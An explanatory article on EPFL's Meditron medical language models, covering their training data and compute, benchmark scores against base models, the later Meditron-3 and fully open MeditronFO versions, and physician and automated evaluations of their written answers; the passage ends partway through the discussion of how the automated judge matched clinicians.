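# EPFL's Meditron medical language models and their evaluation for clinical use

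## What Meditron is and how the 2023 models were trained

Meditron is a family of medical language models from the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a technical university in Switzerland. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. EPFL's researchers took general models that other organisations had published and trained them further on medical material, hoping to make them better at answering medical questions.

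Three professors led the work on the first two models, released in November 2023. Antoine Bosselut, whose laboratory works on language processing, was the principal investigator. Martin Jaggi heads EPFL's machine learning and optimisation laboratory. Mary-Anne Hartley, a physician who then ran a laboratory shared between EPFL and Yale School of Medicine, led the medical side. When EPFL announced the release, Bosselut said the motive was that "access to medical knowledge should be a universal right". The strongest models on medical questions at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2, were closed, and the medical models available for download were much smaller.

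EPFL's *A Large Language Model for Medical Knowledge* lists the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as a research partner, and the training text included the ICRC's guidelines for humanitarian settings. The team released the models for research and warned against using them on patients. Hartley said in Meta's *Meditron* (2024) that the group had decided not to sell Meditron, because impartial testing needs a neutral owner.

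The main versions so far are these:

- November 2023: Meditron-7B and Meditron-70B, built on Llama 2, a general model from Meta.
- April 2024: a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which the team trained within 24 hours, according to Meta.
- Later in 2024: Meditron-3, built on Llama 3.1. LiGHT, Hartley's laboratory, also offers smaller Meditron-3 models built on Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4.
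- May 2026: MeditronFO, short for *Fully Open Meditron* (2026), with public training data. Its base models include Apertus, which EPFL and ETH Zurich developed. The Swiss trade magazine ICTjournal, in *L’EPFL médicalise Apertus et d’autres modèles d’IA ouverts* (2026), reported EPFL's announcement on 19 June.

Hartley's affiliation has changed along the way. LiGHT now gives its homes as EPFL, Ariadne Labs at Harvard and Ashoka University in India.

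### Tokens, parameters and two kinds of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Llama 2 has a fixed vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The small version has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the large version has 70 billion.

In pretraining, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training therefore lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains each next token.

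A general model trained this way can serve as the base model for a medical one. Continued pretraining repeats this training on a large body of text from one field and can change every parameter. Fine-tuning is shorter and uses example questions with their answers. In Meditron's case, the software counted errors only on the answers. For one medical exam, the team fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 questions, going through them three times, whereas continued pretraining processed 48 billion tokens.

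### What went into GAP-Replay

The corpus for continued pretraining is called GAP-Replay, after its guidelines, abstracts, papers and replayed general text. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) gives its size as 48.1 billion tokens, with 46.7 billion used for training and the rest for checking progress.

Full research papers make up 87% of the training data, or 40.7 billion tokens. The team collected about 5 million of them from PubMed and PubMed Central, the public libraries of biomedical research, with a cutoff of August 2023. It replaced bare citation numbers such as "[7]" with the cited paper's title and main author, because the bare numbers would have taught the model to produce citation numbers that refer to nothing. The extraction software had garbled the contents of tables, which hold many of the numbers in medical papers, so the team discarded the contents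 and kept only the captions.

Another 12% comes from 16.1 million abstracts of papers whose full text was not openly available.

Clinical guidelines are recommendations for diagnosing and treating a condition, which expert bodies usually write from the accumulated evidence. The team gathered 46,469 guideline articles from 16 sources, including the World Health Organization, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the ICRC. EPFL emphasized the guidelines in its announcement, but they supply only 107 million of the 46.7 billion training tokens, or 0.2%, and the model went through the corpus only once. WikiDoc, a medical reference written by volunteers, accounts for about 71% of the guideline articles and half of their tokens. The ICRC's 49 documents contain about 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.004% of the corpus.

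The last 1% is non-medical text, included to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a model can lose earlier abilities when it trains on new material. The usual remedy is to mix in some of the old material. Meta had not published Llama 2's training text, so the team used 420 million tokens from RedPajama, a public imitation of it.

### Two weeks on 128 chips

A model with 70 billion parameters does not fit on one graphics processor. Hernández Cano and colleagues used 128 Nvidia A100s, in 16 machines of eight, and adapted Nvidia's training software to divide the work. One copy of the model took up eight machines, or 64 processors. These machines held successive groups of layers, and the eight processors in each machine shared the arithmetic within each layer. The other eight machines held a second copy, which processed different text at the same time.

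This arrangement processed 40,200 tokens a second. At that speed, 48.1 billion tokens take about 332 hours, or just under 14 days, which matches the team's own record of the run. That is a modest amount of compute for a model of this size, and a university cluster could supply it only because Meta had already trained the base model.

### Four exams

Nearly everything known about the 2023 models' abilities comes from multiple-choice tests; a panel of physicians rated written answers separately.

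MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, each a short case with four or five possible answers. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance examinations. Its official test answers are not public, so the team used the 4,183 validation questions. MMLU-Medical has 1,862 questions from nine subjects in a general knowledge test, including professional medicine, nutrition and high-school biology.

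In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a research paper and answers a question about its finding with yes, no or maybe. One item describes 88 procedures with a particular endoscope and asks whether the technique is effective and safe in a community setting (the answer is yes). The 500 test questions require reading comprehension more than medical recall, and the abstracts are the same kind of text that makes up most of GAP-Replay.

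### Which text helped

Continued pretraining at full size was too expensive to repeat, so the team compared data mixtures on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained a copy on each mixture, fine-tuned it on the exams' own training questions and averaged its scores on the four exams. The right-hand column below shows the average without PubMedQA.

| Text used for continued pretraining | Average, four tests (%) | Average without PubMedQA (%) |
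|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-2-7B) | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| Papers | 54.6 | 51.8 |
| Papers, better ones repeated | 54.7 | 52.4 |
| Papers and replay | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Papers, replay, 2 billion tokens of code | 55.5 | 52.6 |
| Papers, replay, 10 billion tokens of code | 49.0 | 46.0 |
| GAP-Replay (guidelines and abstracts added) | 58.9 | 53.8 |

Training on papers alone improved the model a little. Adding general text, about 1% of the mixture, improved it more than the papers had. Adding computer code, which some researchers had expected to improve reasoning, made the model worse, and with 10 billion tokens of code it performed worse than Llama 2, the model it started from.

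Doctors had also scored types of publication for quality, so that trials and reviews would appear more often in the training data than letters and case reports. Hernández Cano and colleagues concluded that this weighting weakened the model, but they compared it with the mixture that included replay. The weighting made almost no difference compared with using unweighted papers alone, which is a fairer comparison.

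The last step, adding guidelines and abstracts, raised the average score from 56.2 to 58.9 and decided the choice of training mixture. The paper's sentence about this step swaps the names of the two mixtures, but its table is clear. All of the gain came from PubMedQA, where the score rose from 63.2 to 74.4. Taken together, scores on the other three tests did not improve. No one tested guidelines without abstracts, but the abstracts are the likelier cause of the gain because they contain fifty times as many tokens as the guidelines and PubMedQA consists of questions about abstracts. The trials therefore give no evidence that the guidelines improved exam scores. The guidelines may have improved the model's written advice, which multiple-choice tests do not measure. The table also has only one figure per mixture and no margin of error, so differences of half a point mean little.

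### How much better than Llama 2?

Meditron-70B had several open competitors in 2023, and the paper's abstract reports a 6-point lead over the best public one. That model was trained differently, so the lead has several causes. Isolating the effect of continued pretraining requires comparing Meditron-70B with Llama-2-70B after giving both the same treatment. The team did this in three main ways.

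In the simplest, each model saw five solved questions in its prompt before the one it had to answer. The team drew these examples at random three times and averaged the results. In the second, they fine-tuned both models on each exam's own training questions. This produced a separate specialist for each exam and not one all-round medical assistant. (MMLU-Medical has no training questions, so the MedMCQA specialist sat that one.)

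In the third treatment, self-consistency, a model fine-tuned on worked explanations answers each question five times, and the most common answer is taken as the final answer. Each time, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, with some randomness in the choice of words. Voting helps because correct reasoning tends to lead to the same option, while mistakes are spread across several options. If each attempt were right 65% of the time and the attempts were independent, at least three of the five would be right 76% of the time. The real benefit is smaller because five attempts by the same model share many of their mistakes. Voting raised Meditron's average by 2.3 points over a single written-out attempt, and Llama 2's by 0.5.

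The cells below give accuracy in percent, Llama-2-70B first and Meditron-70B second.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Medical | 71.3 / 71.5 | 74.7 / 73.6 | 77.9 / 77.6 |
| PubMedQA | 72.8 / 79.8 | 78.0 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 81.6 |
| MedMCQA | 52.4 / 53.3 | 62.7 / 65.1 | 62.6 / 66.0 |
| MedQA, five options | 49.0 / 52.0 | 59.2 / 60.7 | 61.5 / 64.4 |
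| MedQA, four options | 58.4 / 59.8 | 61.3 / 65.4 | 63.8 / 70.2 |
| Average | 60.8 / 63.3 | 67.2 / 69.0 | 69.2 / 72.0 |

Two weeks of continued pretraining raised scores by 1.8 to 2.8 points. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on exam questions, a far smaller job, raised its score from 60.8 to 67.2.

With examples in the prompt, more than half of Meditron's gain comes from PubMedQA, and for the 7-billion-parameter models nearly all of it does. Part of the reason may be that Meditron is less sensitive to the choice of examples. Llama-2-70B's PubMedQA score varied by about 7 points depending on which examples were used, while Meditron's varied by half a point. Meditron's training data may also have included some of the test material, since PubMedQA's answers come from the conclusions of published abstracts and the model was trained on 16 million abstracts. The check for duplicates that Hernández Cano and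 colleagues describe covers MedQA, not PubMedQA.

The team also tested the 70B model at intervals during training. It made most of its gain on PubMedQA in the first 10 billion tokens. On every other test, it was slightly below Llama 2 after 31 billion tokens and scored higher only in the last third of training.

After both Meditron and Llama 2 were fine-tuned on 200,000 questions in the PubMedQA format, Meditron's lead on PubMedQA shrank to 2 points, or ten questions out of 500. PubMedQA then accounts for about a fifth of Meditron's overall lead, and a tenth with voting. Most of the rest comes from MedQA, which the average counts twice, as four-option and five-option versions of the same 1,273 questions. With only the five-option version in the average, the lead with voting falls from 2.8 points to 1.9. On MMLU-Medical, the fine-tuned Meditron scored slightly lower than Llama 2.

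The gain on licensing-style questions is still probably real. With voting, the 6.4-point gain on four-option MedQA amounts to about 80 questions, and the MedMCQA score also rose. But the improvement is small, and some of the headline results depend little on it. For instance, Meditron-70B passed the human pass mark of 60% on five-option MedQA, but so did the fine-tuned Llama-2-70B when it wrote out its reasoning.

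Meditron-70B drew attention in 2023 for how close its scores came to those of closed models. EPFL reported that it beat GPT-3.5 and Google's first Med-PaLM and came within 5% of GPT-4 and 10% of Med-PaLM 2. The team took the other models' scores from those models' own papers, so the models were not all tested the same way, and the comparison is now only of historical interest. Meditron-70B's best MedQA score was 70.2%. Google's small MedGemma 2, an open medical model released on 3 December 2026, scores 82.3%, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs the exam on new models for its *MedQA* leaderboard because the best ones had reached about 96.5%.

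## Later versions, open data and whether medical training still helps

In April 2024, the team from EPFL and Yale trained a Llama 3 model within 24 hours. According to Meta, it beat every open model of its size on MedQA and MedMCQA. The team had spent most of its effort collecting and checking medical text, which it could reuse with any new base model.

### Meditron-3

The main Meditron-3 models, built on Llama 3.1, have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Alexandre Sallinen and colleagues described the method in a 2025 workshop paper, *Llama-3-Meditron*.

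The developers again began with continued pretraining, but selected papers more strictly. They favoured systematic reviews, randomised trials, practice guidelines and late-phase drug trials, left out veterinary work, and had doctors at Lausanne's university hospital check the selection. They also added 34 million tokens of medical textbooks and about 46,000 guideline articles. In the 2023 experiments, favouring better types of paper had brought almost no benefit, and the workshop paper reports no separate test of the stricter selection.

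The larger change was in fine-tuning. In 2023 the team made a separate model for each exam. This time it used instruction tuning, which teaches a model to carry out requests, to train one model on about 607,000 examples. About two-thirds are exam questions, to which Llama 3.1 70B added explanations with the help of web searches. Another 86,000 are synthetic conversations based on hospital discharge summaries, in which the assistant suggests a test or treatment and the user reports the result. The team also included 32,000 critiques of exam answers, hoping the model would learn to notice weak answers of its own.

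For the 8B model, the team designed MediTree, a diagnostic procedure that involves no further training. The model asks about symptoms, treatment, travel and family history, and updates a written description of the patient. It then answers the case eight times, with a lot of randomness, and each answer can propose several diagnoses. From each diagnosis's share pᵢ of all the suggestions, the software computes the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is low when the answers agree. If six of eight suggestions are heart failure and two other diseases get one each, H is about 1.06. If four diseases get two suggestions each, H is 2. If H is above a set threshold, the model tries again with a modified prompt. Otherwise, MediTree returns the most frequent diagnosis.

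The paper's results table has no separate line for MediTree, so its contribution is unknown.

On MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA together, the 70B model averaged 77.3%, against 75.1% for Llama 3 70B. The 8B model averaged 65.9%, against 64.1% for Llama 3 8B. The paper's abstract reports a lead of over 3 points for the 8B model, which does not match the table. These gains are about as large as those of 2023. The new base model made much more difference. Without extra medical training, Llama 3 70B scored higher than the fine-tuned Meditron-70B with voting.

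It is unclear whether the public can download the instruction-tuned model. According to the model card that OpenMeditron published with the 70B version's files, the Meditron-3 models "have NOT been fine-tuned or instruction-tuned". Yet the card's list of training data includes synthetic diagnostic conversations and exam questions enriched by a language model, much like the material in the workshop paper's instruction set. EPFLiGHT's *Meditron3-8B*, the card for the smaller model, contains the same statement and lists the 70B Llama as the base, so someone evidently copied the text without adapting it. The team may have mixed the questions and conversations into continued pretraining and released that version, but the cards and the paper don't make this clear.

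### What an outsider can check

Sallinen and colleagues submitted their paper with "open-source" in the title. The published title has "open-weight" instead, which is more accurate.

Outsiders can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers, test it and train it further. In *MedGemma on HealthBench*, Luginbuhl (2026) tested a small medical model from Google on consumer hardware for $39. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer to each conversation, 48,562 criteria in all, and another language model checks which of them an answer meets.

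Outsiders cannot look up what an open-weight model learned from. With a fully open model, anyone can search the training data for a leaked test question or an outdated dose, remove a suspect source and retrain the model to see what changes. This requires the data and code for both the base model and the medical training.

| Model | Base model's data | Medical training data | Medical training code | Licence for the weights |
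|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | Withheld | Partly released | Released | Llama 2 licence |
| Meditron-3 | Withheld | Described, not released | Withheld | Llama 3.1 licence |
| MedGemma-27B | Withheld | Public sets named, synthetic data withheld | Withheld | Google's own terms |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Released | Released | Released | Apache 2.0 |

Only 8 of the 16 sources of Meditron-70B's guideline data allow others to republish their text. The team therefore released about 36,000 of the 46,469 articles, according to the instructions from epfl-llm, and supplied software for collecting the rest from the original websites. That total makes the data look more open than it is, because about 33,000 of the released articles come from WikiDoc, a volunteer-written reference that allows republication. The release includes only about a fifth of the articles from the other 15 sources.

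MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google built on its general model Gemma 3, is somewhat more open than EPFL's account suggests. According to *Fully Open Meditron*, Google discloses neither its training data nor its method for generating synthetic data. But the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) names the public question sets used for text training and gives the number of examples from each. EPFL used nearly the same sets for MeditronFO. Google also had a large model write about 200,000 new questions, showing it five existing ones each time. EPFL later generated exam questions in much the same way but, unlike Google, published them.

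The MeditronFO models learn from answers generated by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model whose training data OpenAI has not published. An auditor can read every example in the corpus but cannot trace an error in it back to that training data. The team lists replacing GPT-OSS-120B with a fully open model as future work. Reuse is more limited than the models' Apache licence suggests, because the team released the corpus for research use and one of its question sets cannot be used commercially.

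### How the team made MeditronFO

MeditronFO drops continued pretraining, the step that took two weeks in 2023. The team took general models that could already hold a conversation and fine-tuned them on 601,519 medical questions with answers, about 150 million tokens. The questions come from four places:

- Eight public question sets supplied 216,719, of which 84% are from MedMCQA.
- GPT-OSS-120B wrote 214,654 new exam-style questions, modelled on the public ones.
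- It wrote another 145,681 multiple-choice cases from clinical guidelines.
- It also wrote 24,465 open-ended cases, modelled on those that clinicians had written for MOOVE, EPFL's platform for testing medical models.

The synthetic questions make up 64% of the total. The team added them to cover the kinds of cases that public exams neglect. In the open-ended set, for example, 32% of cases are life-threatening, compared with 9% in the source material.

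EPFL advertised a corpus drawn from more than 46,000 guidelines, but the real number must be much lower. The software requested ten questions per guideline, so 145,681 questions correspond to about 14,600 guidelines. EPFLiGHT's *Apertus 70B MeditronFO*, an undated and apparently later model card, gives 14,192. The number is probably lower because the physicians advising the project had WikiDoc excluded as a low-quality source.

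GPT-OSS-120B also wrote out the reasoning for each answer. When a question had a reference answer, the software ran the model up to eight times and kept a response only if it reached that answer. This removes many wrong answers, but a response can still reach the right option through bad reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B itself generated the reference answers for the new multiple-choice questions.

The team describes the corpus as "clinician-audited", which is easy to misread. Four physicians reviewed the prompts used to generate the synthetic questions and changed several of them. They also checked three question-and-answer pairs for each type of prompt, out of some 385,000 synthetic examples. A review of that size can reveal a badly designed prompt but will miss most individual errors, as the team acknowledges.

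To keep test questions out of the training data, the software flagged any example that shared eight consecutive tokens with a test question, and deleted it if the two texts were similar enough overall. This method can miss questions that GPT-OSS-120B reworded. The preprint's list of tests checked this way omits HealthBench. According to the later card, the team checked against all its tests and removed 4,197 examples.

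Fine-tuning Apertus-70B took 6 hours and 39 minutes on 32 Nvidia GH200 processors, or 213 processor-hours. The 2023 training run used about 42,500 processor-hours on an older chip. A hospital group or a health ministry could afford to repeat the new fine-tuning, which makes retraining a practical option.

### What the scores show

The table gives averages over five tests: MedMCQA, MedQA, PubMedQA, HealthBench and MedXpertQA. MedXpertQA is a harder exam, and the team had not used its questions for training. The last row shows Google's medical version of the same Gemma model.

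| Base model | Before (%) | After medical training (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 47.2 | 53.8 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 48.3 | 53.2 | 4.9 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 50.7 | 51.4 | 0.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 35.6 | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 31.9 | 42.7 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.6 | 58.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B, as MedGemma | 57.6 | 60.7 | 3.1 |

(The preprint gives OLMo a starting average of 51.5 and a gain of only 1.65, but the five scores it lists for OLMo average 48.3.)

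Every model improved overall, but the team estimates that only gains above 2.5 points are clearly more than chance. The smaller gains for EuroLLM-22B and Gemma may therefore be due to chance. EuroLLM-22B's score on MedQA fell by more than 3 points.

The two small models gained most, but much of that gain is probably an artefact. Apertus-8B's score on PubMedQA rose from 37.6 to 75.6, which accounts for 7.6 points of its 12.8-point overall gain. In EPFLiGHT's *Apertus 8B MeditronFO*, another of the apparently later cards, the same base model scores 74.3 on PubMedQA before any medical training and 71.4 after it, and the overall gain is only 5.9 points. The earlier score of 37.6 may have come from how the test was set up or how the answers were read. EuroLLM-9B's PubMedQA score also jumped, from 40.0 to 67.4, so its gain may be inflated too.

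The later cards are based on a smaller corpus and a different HealthBench grader, yet Apertus-70B's gain hardly changes, at 6.2 points. OLMo's gain is 7.0 points, according to EPFLiGHT's *OLMo 2 32B MeditronFO*. Medical fine-tuning seems to help these two models, by about 9 and 6 points on MedQA and by 10 and 15 on HealthBench.

### Medical knowledge or a better way of answering?

The gains on exams and on HealthBench appear to have different causes. In one experiment, the team had a smaller general model, Qwen 3 30B, write the training answers instead of GPT-OSS-120B. Apertus-70B then scored 73.1 on MedQA rather than 68.6. But on HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, it scored only 14.4, compared with 40.1 for the standard MeditronFO version and 32.3 for Apertus-70B without medical training. Training on medical questions is therefore not enough to produce good written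 advice, and the result depends heavily on which model wrote the answers.

Medical training can also weaken a model's general abilities. Apertus-70B's average on three general tests fell from 54.1 to 40.7 after medical training, mostly because it became worse at following instructions about the form of an answer. OLMo's average rose slightly, so the loss is not inevitable. The team recovered most of the loss, raising the average to 50.1, by replay, which meant adding a 10% subset of Tülu 3, a public collection of general instructions and answers.

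With replay, the model kept its exam gains and improved on MedQA, but it lost most of its gains on written answers. Its HealthBench Hard score fell back to 32.6, its level before medical training. In Auto-MOOVE, where another language model compares two answers, its win rate against the original Apertus dropped from 79.6% to 57.7%, with 50% meaning no difference. The team left replay out of the standard recipe. The advantage in written answers disappeared so easily that it looks more like a learned style of answering than medical knowledge, although a clearer or more complete style can still be useful to a doctor.

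As in 2023, the guidelines made no measurable difference. Apertus-70B averaged 54.3 without the guideline questions and 53.8 with them. Removing the public exam questions had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 49.7.

Meditron-3 70B fell further below its base model than any MeditronFO model did. It scored 13.1 on HealthBench Hard, against 20.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 45.6 on the general tests, against 71.0. Medical training may not explain the whole gap. Llama's score of 84.7 for following instructions suggests that the team tested Meta's instruction-tuned version. If the public Meditron-3 weights never went through instruction tuning, this could also have lowered Meditron-3's scores.

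### Specialised or general models?

Independent researchers had already questioned the value of medical versions. *Fully Open Meditron* cites a 2025 study by Felix Dorfner and colleagues, who chose tests that the medical models had probably not trained on. Most medical models did worse than general ones, especially on tasks that required more than medical knowledge. On case questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30%, while the general Llama 3 8B scored 64.3%. At 70 billion parameters, the two kinds of model were about equal on cases from another journal.

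Whether medical training helps can depend on the test. MedGemma, Google's medically trained version of Gemma, scored higher than Gemma on MedQA (86.1 versus 76.2) but lower on HealthBench (55.9 versus 57.5). EPFL's version of Gemma scored 58.0 on HealthBench but only 77.6 on MedQA.

The choice of base model matters more than either kind of medical training. Gemma-3-27B without medical training outscores Apertus-70B-MeditronFO, which is more than twice its size. In the preprint's comparison using HealthBench Hard, GPT-OSS-120B, the general model that wrote the training answers, averages 62.5, compared with 57.9 for MedGemma and 56.5 for the best MeditronFO model.

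HealthBench scores from different publications cannot establish how far ahead the leading general models are. OpenAI reported a score of 30.0 for GPT-OSS-120B on HealthBench Hard, whereas EPFL, using a Qwen model as the grader, reported 48.6. On the full test, OpenAI's highest score in that comparison was 59.8, for its o3 model. Both models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about the strongest general models of late 2026.

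The developers also defend MeditronFO for reasons other than its scores. In EPFL's announcement, Xavier Theimer-Lienhard, the doctoral student who leads Meditron, argued that nobody would trust a clinician whose training could not be verified. Hartley wanted health systems to keep "greater ownership" of the technology because an outside supplier's priorities may not match local needs.

Local control, however, requires only open weights. Google Research's *MedGemma* makes the same argument for Google's models, which developers can modify and run on their own machines while keeping patients' data private. GPT-OSS-120B also allows this and scores higher. Full openness also lets users inspect the training data and repeat the training, but for now it requires a weaker base model. A regulator investigating where a model's errors come from might accept that trade-off, but a clinic that only wants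 the best answers available offline would have little reason to.

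## How clinicians and an automated judge rated the answers

EPFL's researchers asked doctors to rate written answers because exam scores don't measure whether a model would notice a missing fact or refuse to help someone harm themselves. Exam questions include the necessary facts and list the right answer among the options, whereas real questions often leave out something important or start from a mistake, and the best answer may depend on which drugs the local clinic stocks. The researchers later used another language model for much of the rating.

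### Sixteen physicians and 244 questions

In *MEDITRON: Open Medical Foundation Models Adapted for Clinical Practice* (2024), Chen, Romanou and colleagues recruited 16 physicians to test Meditron-70B. The physicians had a median of 14 years in practice and experience in 17 countries. They wrote open-ended questions meant to expose the model's weaknesses, revised them together and kept the 244 that a majority considered relevant. Of these, 141 are written from a patient's point of view and 103 from a doctor's.

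One question is about a ten-year-old in Uganda who has a positive malaria test and cannot take medicine by mouth. Another comes from a user who believes she is pregnant in her knee. Two questions describe the same chest pain, one in a woman and one in a man, because doctors have tended to take it less seriously in women. Others ask whether bleach cures Covid-19 or request help with self-harm.

Meditron-70B generated 15 replies to each question and selected the one most consistent with the rest as its answer. The physicians received two answers to each question and knew only that an AI system had written them. Seven to thirteen physicians rated each answer on 17 criteria, using a five-point scale.

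The table gives the share of positive ratings. The last column is Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement between raters that equals 1 when they agree completely.

| Criterion | Positive ratings (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate tone | 98 | 0.96 |
| Suitable vocabulary | 97 | 0.96 |
| No harmful bias | 95 | 0.94 |
| Understood the question | 94 | 0.93 |
| Clarity | 94 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 92 | 0.88 |
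| Logical reasoning | 90 | 0.85 |
| Sound factual basis | 87 | 0.78 |
| Relevant content | 87 | 0.79 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 86 | 0.82 |
| Fits the local context | 85 | 0.78 |
| Little or no possible harm | 81 | 0.71 |
| Follows clinical guidelines | 80 | 0.63 |
| Helpfulness | 80 | 0.66 |
| Convincing to the physician | 76 | 0.58 |
| Appropriate confidence | 76 | 0.54 |
| Completeness | 70 | 0.43 |

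The caption to the paper's chart of these results claims positive ratings above 75% on every criterion, but completeness received 70%.

Meditron did best on manner and worst on completeness. The physicians also agreed least about completeness and confidence, and only a little more about whether an answer followed guidelines. The differences in agreement are partly expected, because raters necessarily agree when nearly all of them give top marks. Still, the 80% for following guidelines is less certain than the 98% for tone.

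Chen and colleagues report that 9% of answers could cause severe harm if someone followed them exactly. The questions were designed to provoke failures, so this is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. But an ordinary user would probably see a single reply, not the best of 15.

After rating the answers, each physician named the level of human expertise that Meditron had shown. Fourteen of the 16, or 87%, chose a medical resident or someone more senior. Five chose a resident, four a chief resident, two a head of service and three a "medical oracle". A second caption gives the share above resident level as 67%, but the categories above resident add up to 57%. These overall impressions from 16 people cannot establish that the model performs like a resident.

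### Ratings without a comparison

The same physicians wrote the questions, helped to design the criteria and rated the answers. The paper describes them as independent, yet its author list includes 16 members of the "Clinical Evaluation Group", apparently the same panel. A separate group of raters would have been a better check on the model, although the physicians' involvement does not make their ratings wrong, and they were free to ask hard questions.

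A bigger problem is that the main text reports no ratings for answers written by doctors or other models. Meditron's 80% for following guidelines would be impressive if doctors had scored 70% on these questions, but worrying if they had scored 95%. Without ratings for Llama 2, readers also cannot tell from the study whether medical training improved the written answers.

Researchers elsewhere have compared language models with clinicians. In the Kenyan study *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5 for following guidelines, while the language models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. In the Rwandan study *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, six senior doctors rated answers from local clinicians and from five models.

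The physicians judged only Meditron's first reply. They expected the model to ask when a question left the country or legal system unclear, and many of the errors they saw arose because it answered anyway. A longer conversation might have fixed some of these answers, though the study gives no evidence that Meditron would have asked the right questions. Answers often received low marks for trust because some physicians wanted references and the answers had none.

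### MOOVE

The 2024 preprint announced a larger, ongoing version of this exercise called MOOVE (Massive Online Open Validation and Evaluation), in which doctors submit difficult cases and assess the models' replies. According to Meta, Hartley described the doctors as volunteers, many from places with few medical resources, whose criticism would help improve the next model. But the summary of a 2024 talk at the Applied ML Days conference refers to "incentivized" evaluations, so at least some participants may have received something in return.

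On the platform, a clinician sees a case with two answers in random order and without the models' names. The clinician chooses the better answer and scores both from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A negative score means the answer is misleading, unsafe or otherwise unacceptable. Unlike the 16-physician study, this design compares models with each other.

At Lausanne University Hospital (CHUV), which ran its own branch, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 cases and made over 12,500 evaluations. The developers used this material to adjust a 70-billion-parameter Meditron-3 model to the clinicians' preferences and to assess the result. CHUV reports significant improvements on 11 criteria, including safety, and performance comparable to leading proprietary systems. In its summary, CHUV gives no scores and does not explain how the team separated the evaluations used for training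 from those used for testing.

By August 2026, the wider project had collected 26,804 comparisons from at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, covering 9,236 different prompts and 13 models. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) used these comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* to examine whether the answers clinicians prefer are also safer.

They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score s. The probability that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance. They then compared the ranking with the share of harmlessness ratings at −1 or −2, which they counted as failures. Five of the models show the problem:

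| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.01 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.53 | 6.8 |

The Meditron version of Llama 3.3 scored 0.28 higher than Llama 3.3, which corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons, but it failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote MeditronFO's training answers, was the most preferred model and had the highest failure rate.

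These figures cannot rank the models by danger, because the models did not all answer the same cases. Some received many heart tracings, which they read very badly, and clinicians may have given one Llama version harder questions than the other. The results do show that a high preference score is no guarantee of a low failure rate. Across the 12 models in the paper's results table, the rank correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is close to zero. (The paper's chart gives −0.64, which the table does not reproduce.)

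Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the variation in clinicians' choices than ratings for accuracy and harmlessness did. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient to someone else explained almost none of it. To give accuracy and harmlessness more weight, the researchers reversed any vote in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on either one, and recalculated the ranking.

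The results table contains no MeditronFO model. The evidence on MeditronFO's written answers comes mostly from automated ratings.

### How Auto-MOOVE works

Asking clinicians to compare every new version would take too long, so the MeditronFO team built an automated judge. *Fully Open Meditron* presents Auto-MOOVE as a method validated against 204 human raters. It works as follows:

1. The software takes a case from MOOVE and collects an answer from each of two models.
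2. It gives the case and both answers to a third language model, in random order because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first.
3. The judge declares a winner or a tie and scores each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.
4. The software matches the answers to their models again and adds up the results, over 12,602 comparisons for each pair of models.

The adjusted win rate is the share of wins plus half the share of ties. A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has an adjusted win rate of 60%. A rate of 50% means that neither model is ahead.

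To find out whether the judge chooses as clinicians do, the team used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a doctor and an automated judge each pick the better answer, A or B, in 100 pairs. Both choose A in 40 pairs and both choose B in 30, so they agree 70% of the time. The doctor chooses A 60 times and the judge 50 times. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose A in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and both choose B in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

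### How well the judge matched clinicians

Clinicians often disagree about which answer is better, and they agree with the judge somewhat less than with one another. With ties included, the judge's kappa against the human panel was 0.23, while the mean kappa between each of the 204 human raters and the consensus of the others was 0.32. Without ties, the figures were 0.49 for the judge and 0.54 for 156 human raters.

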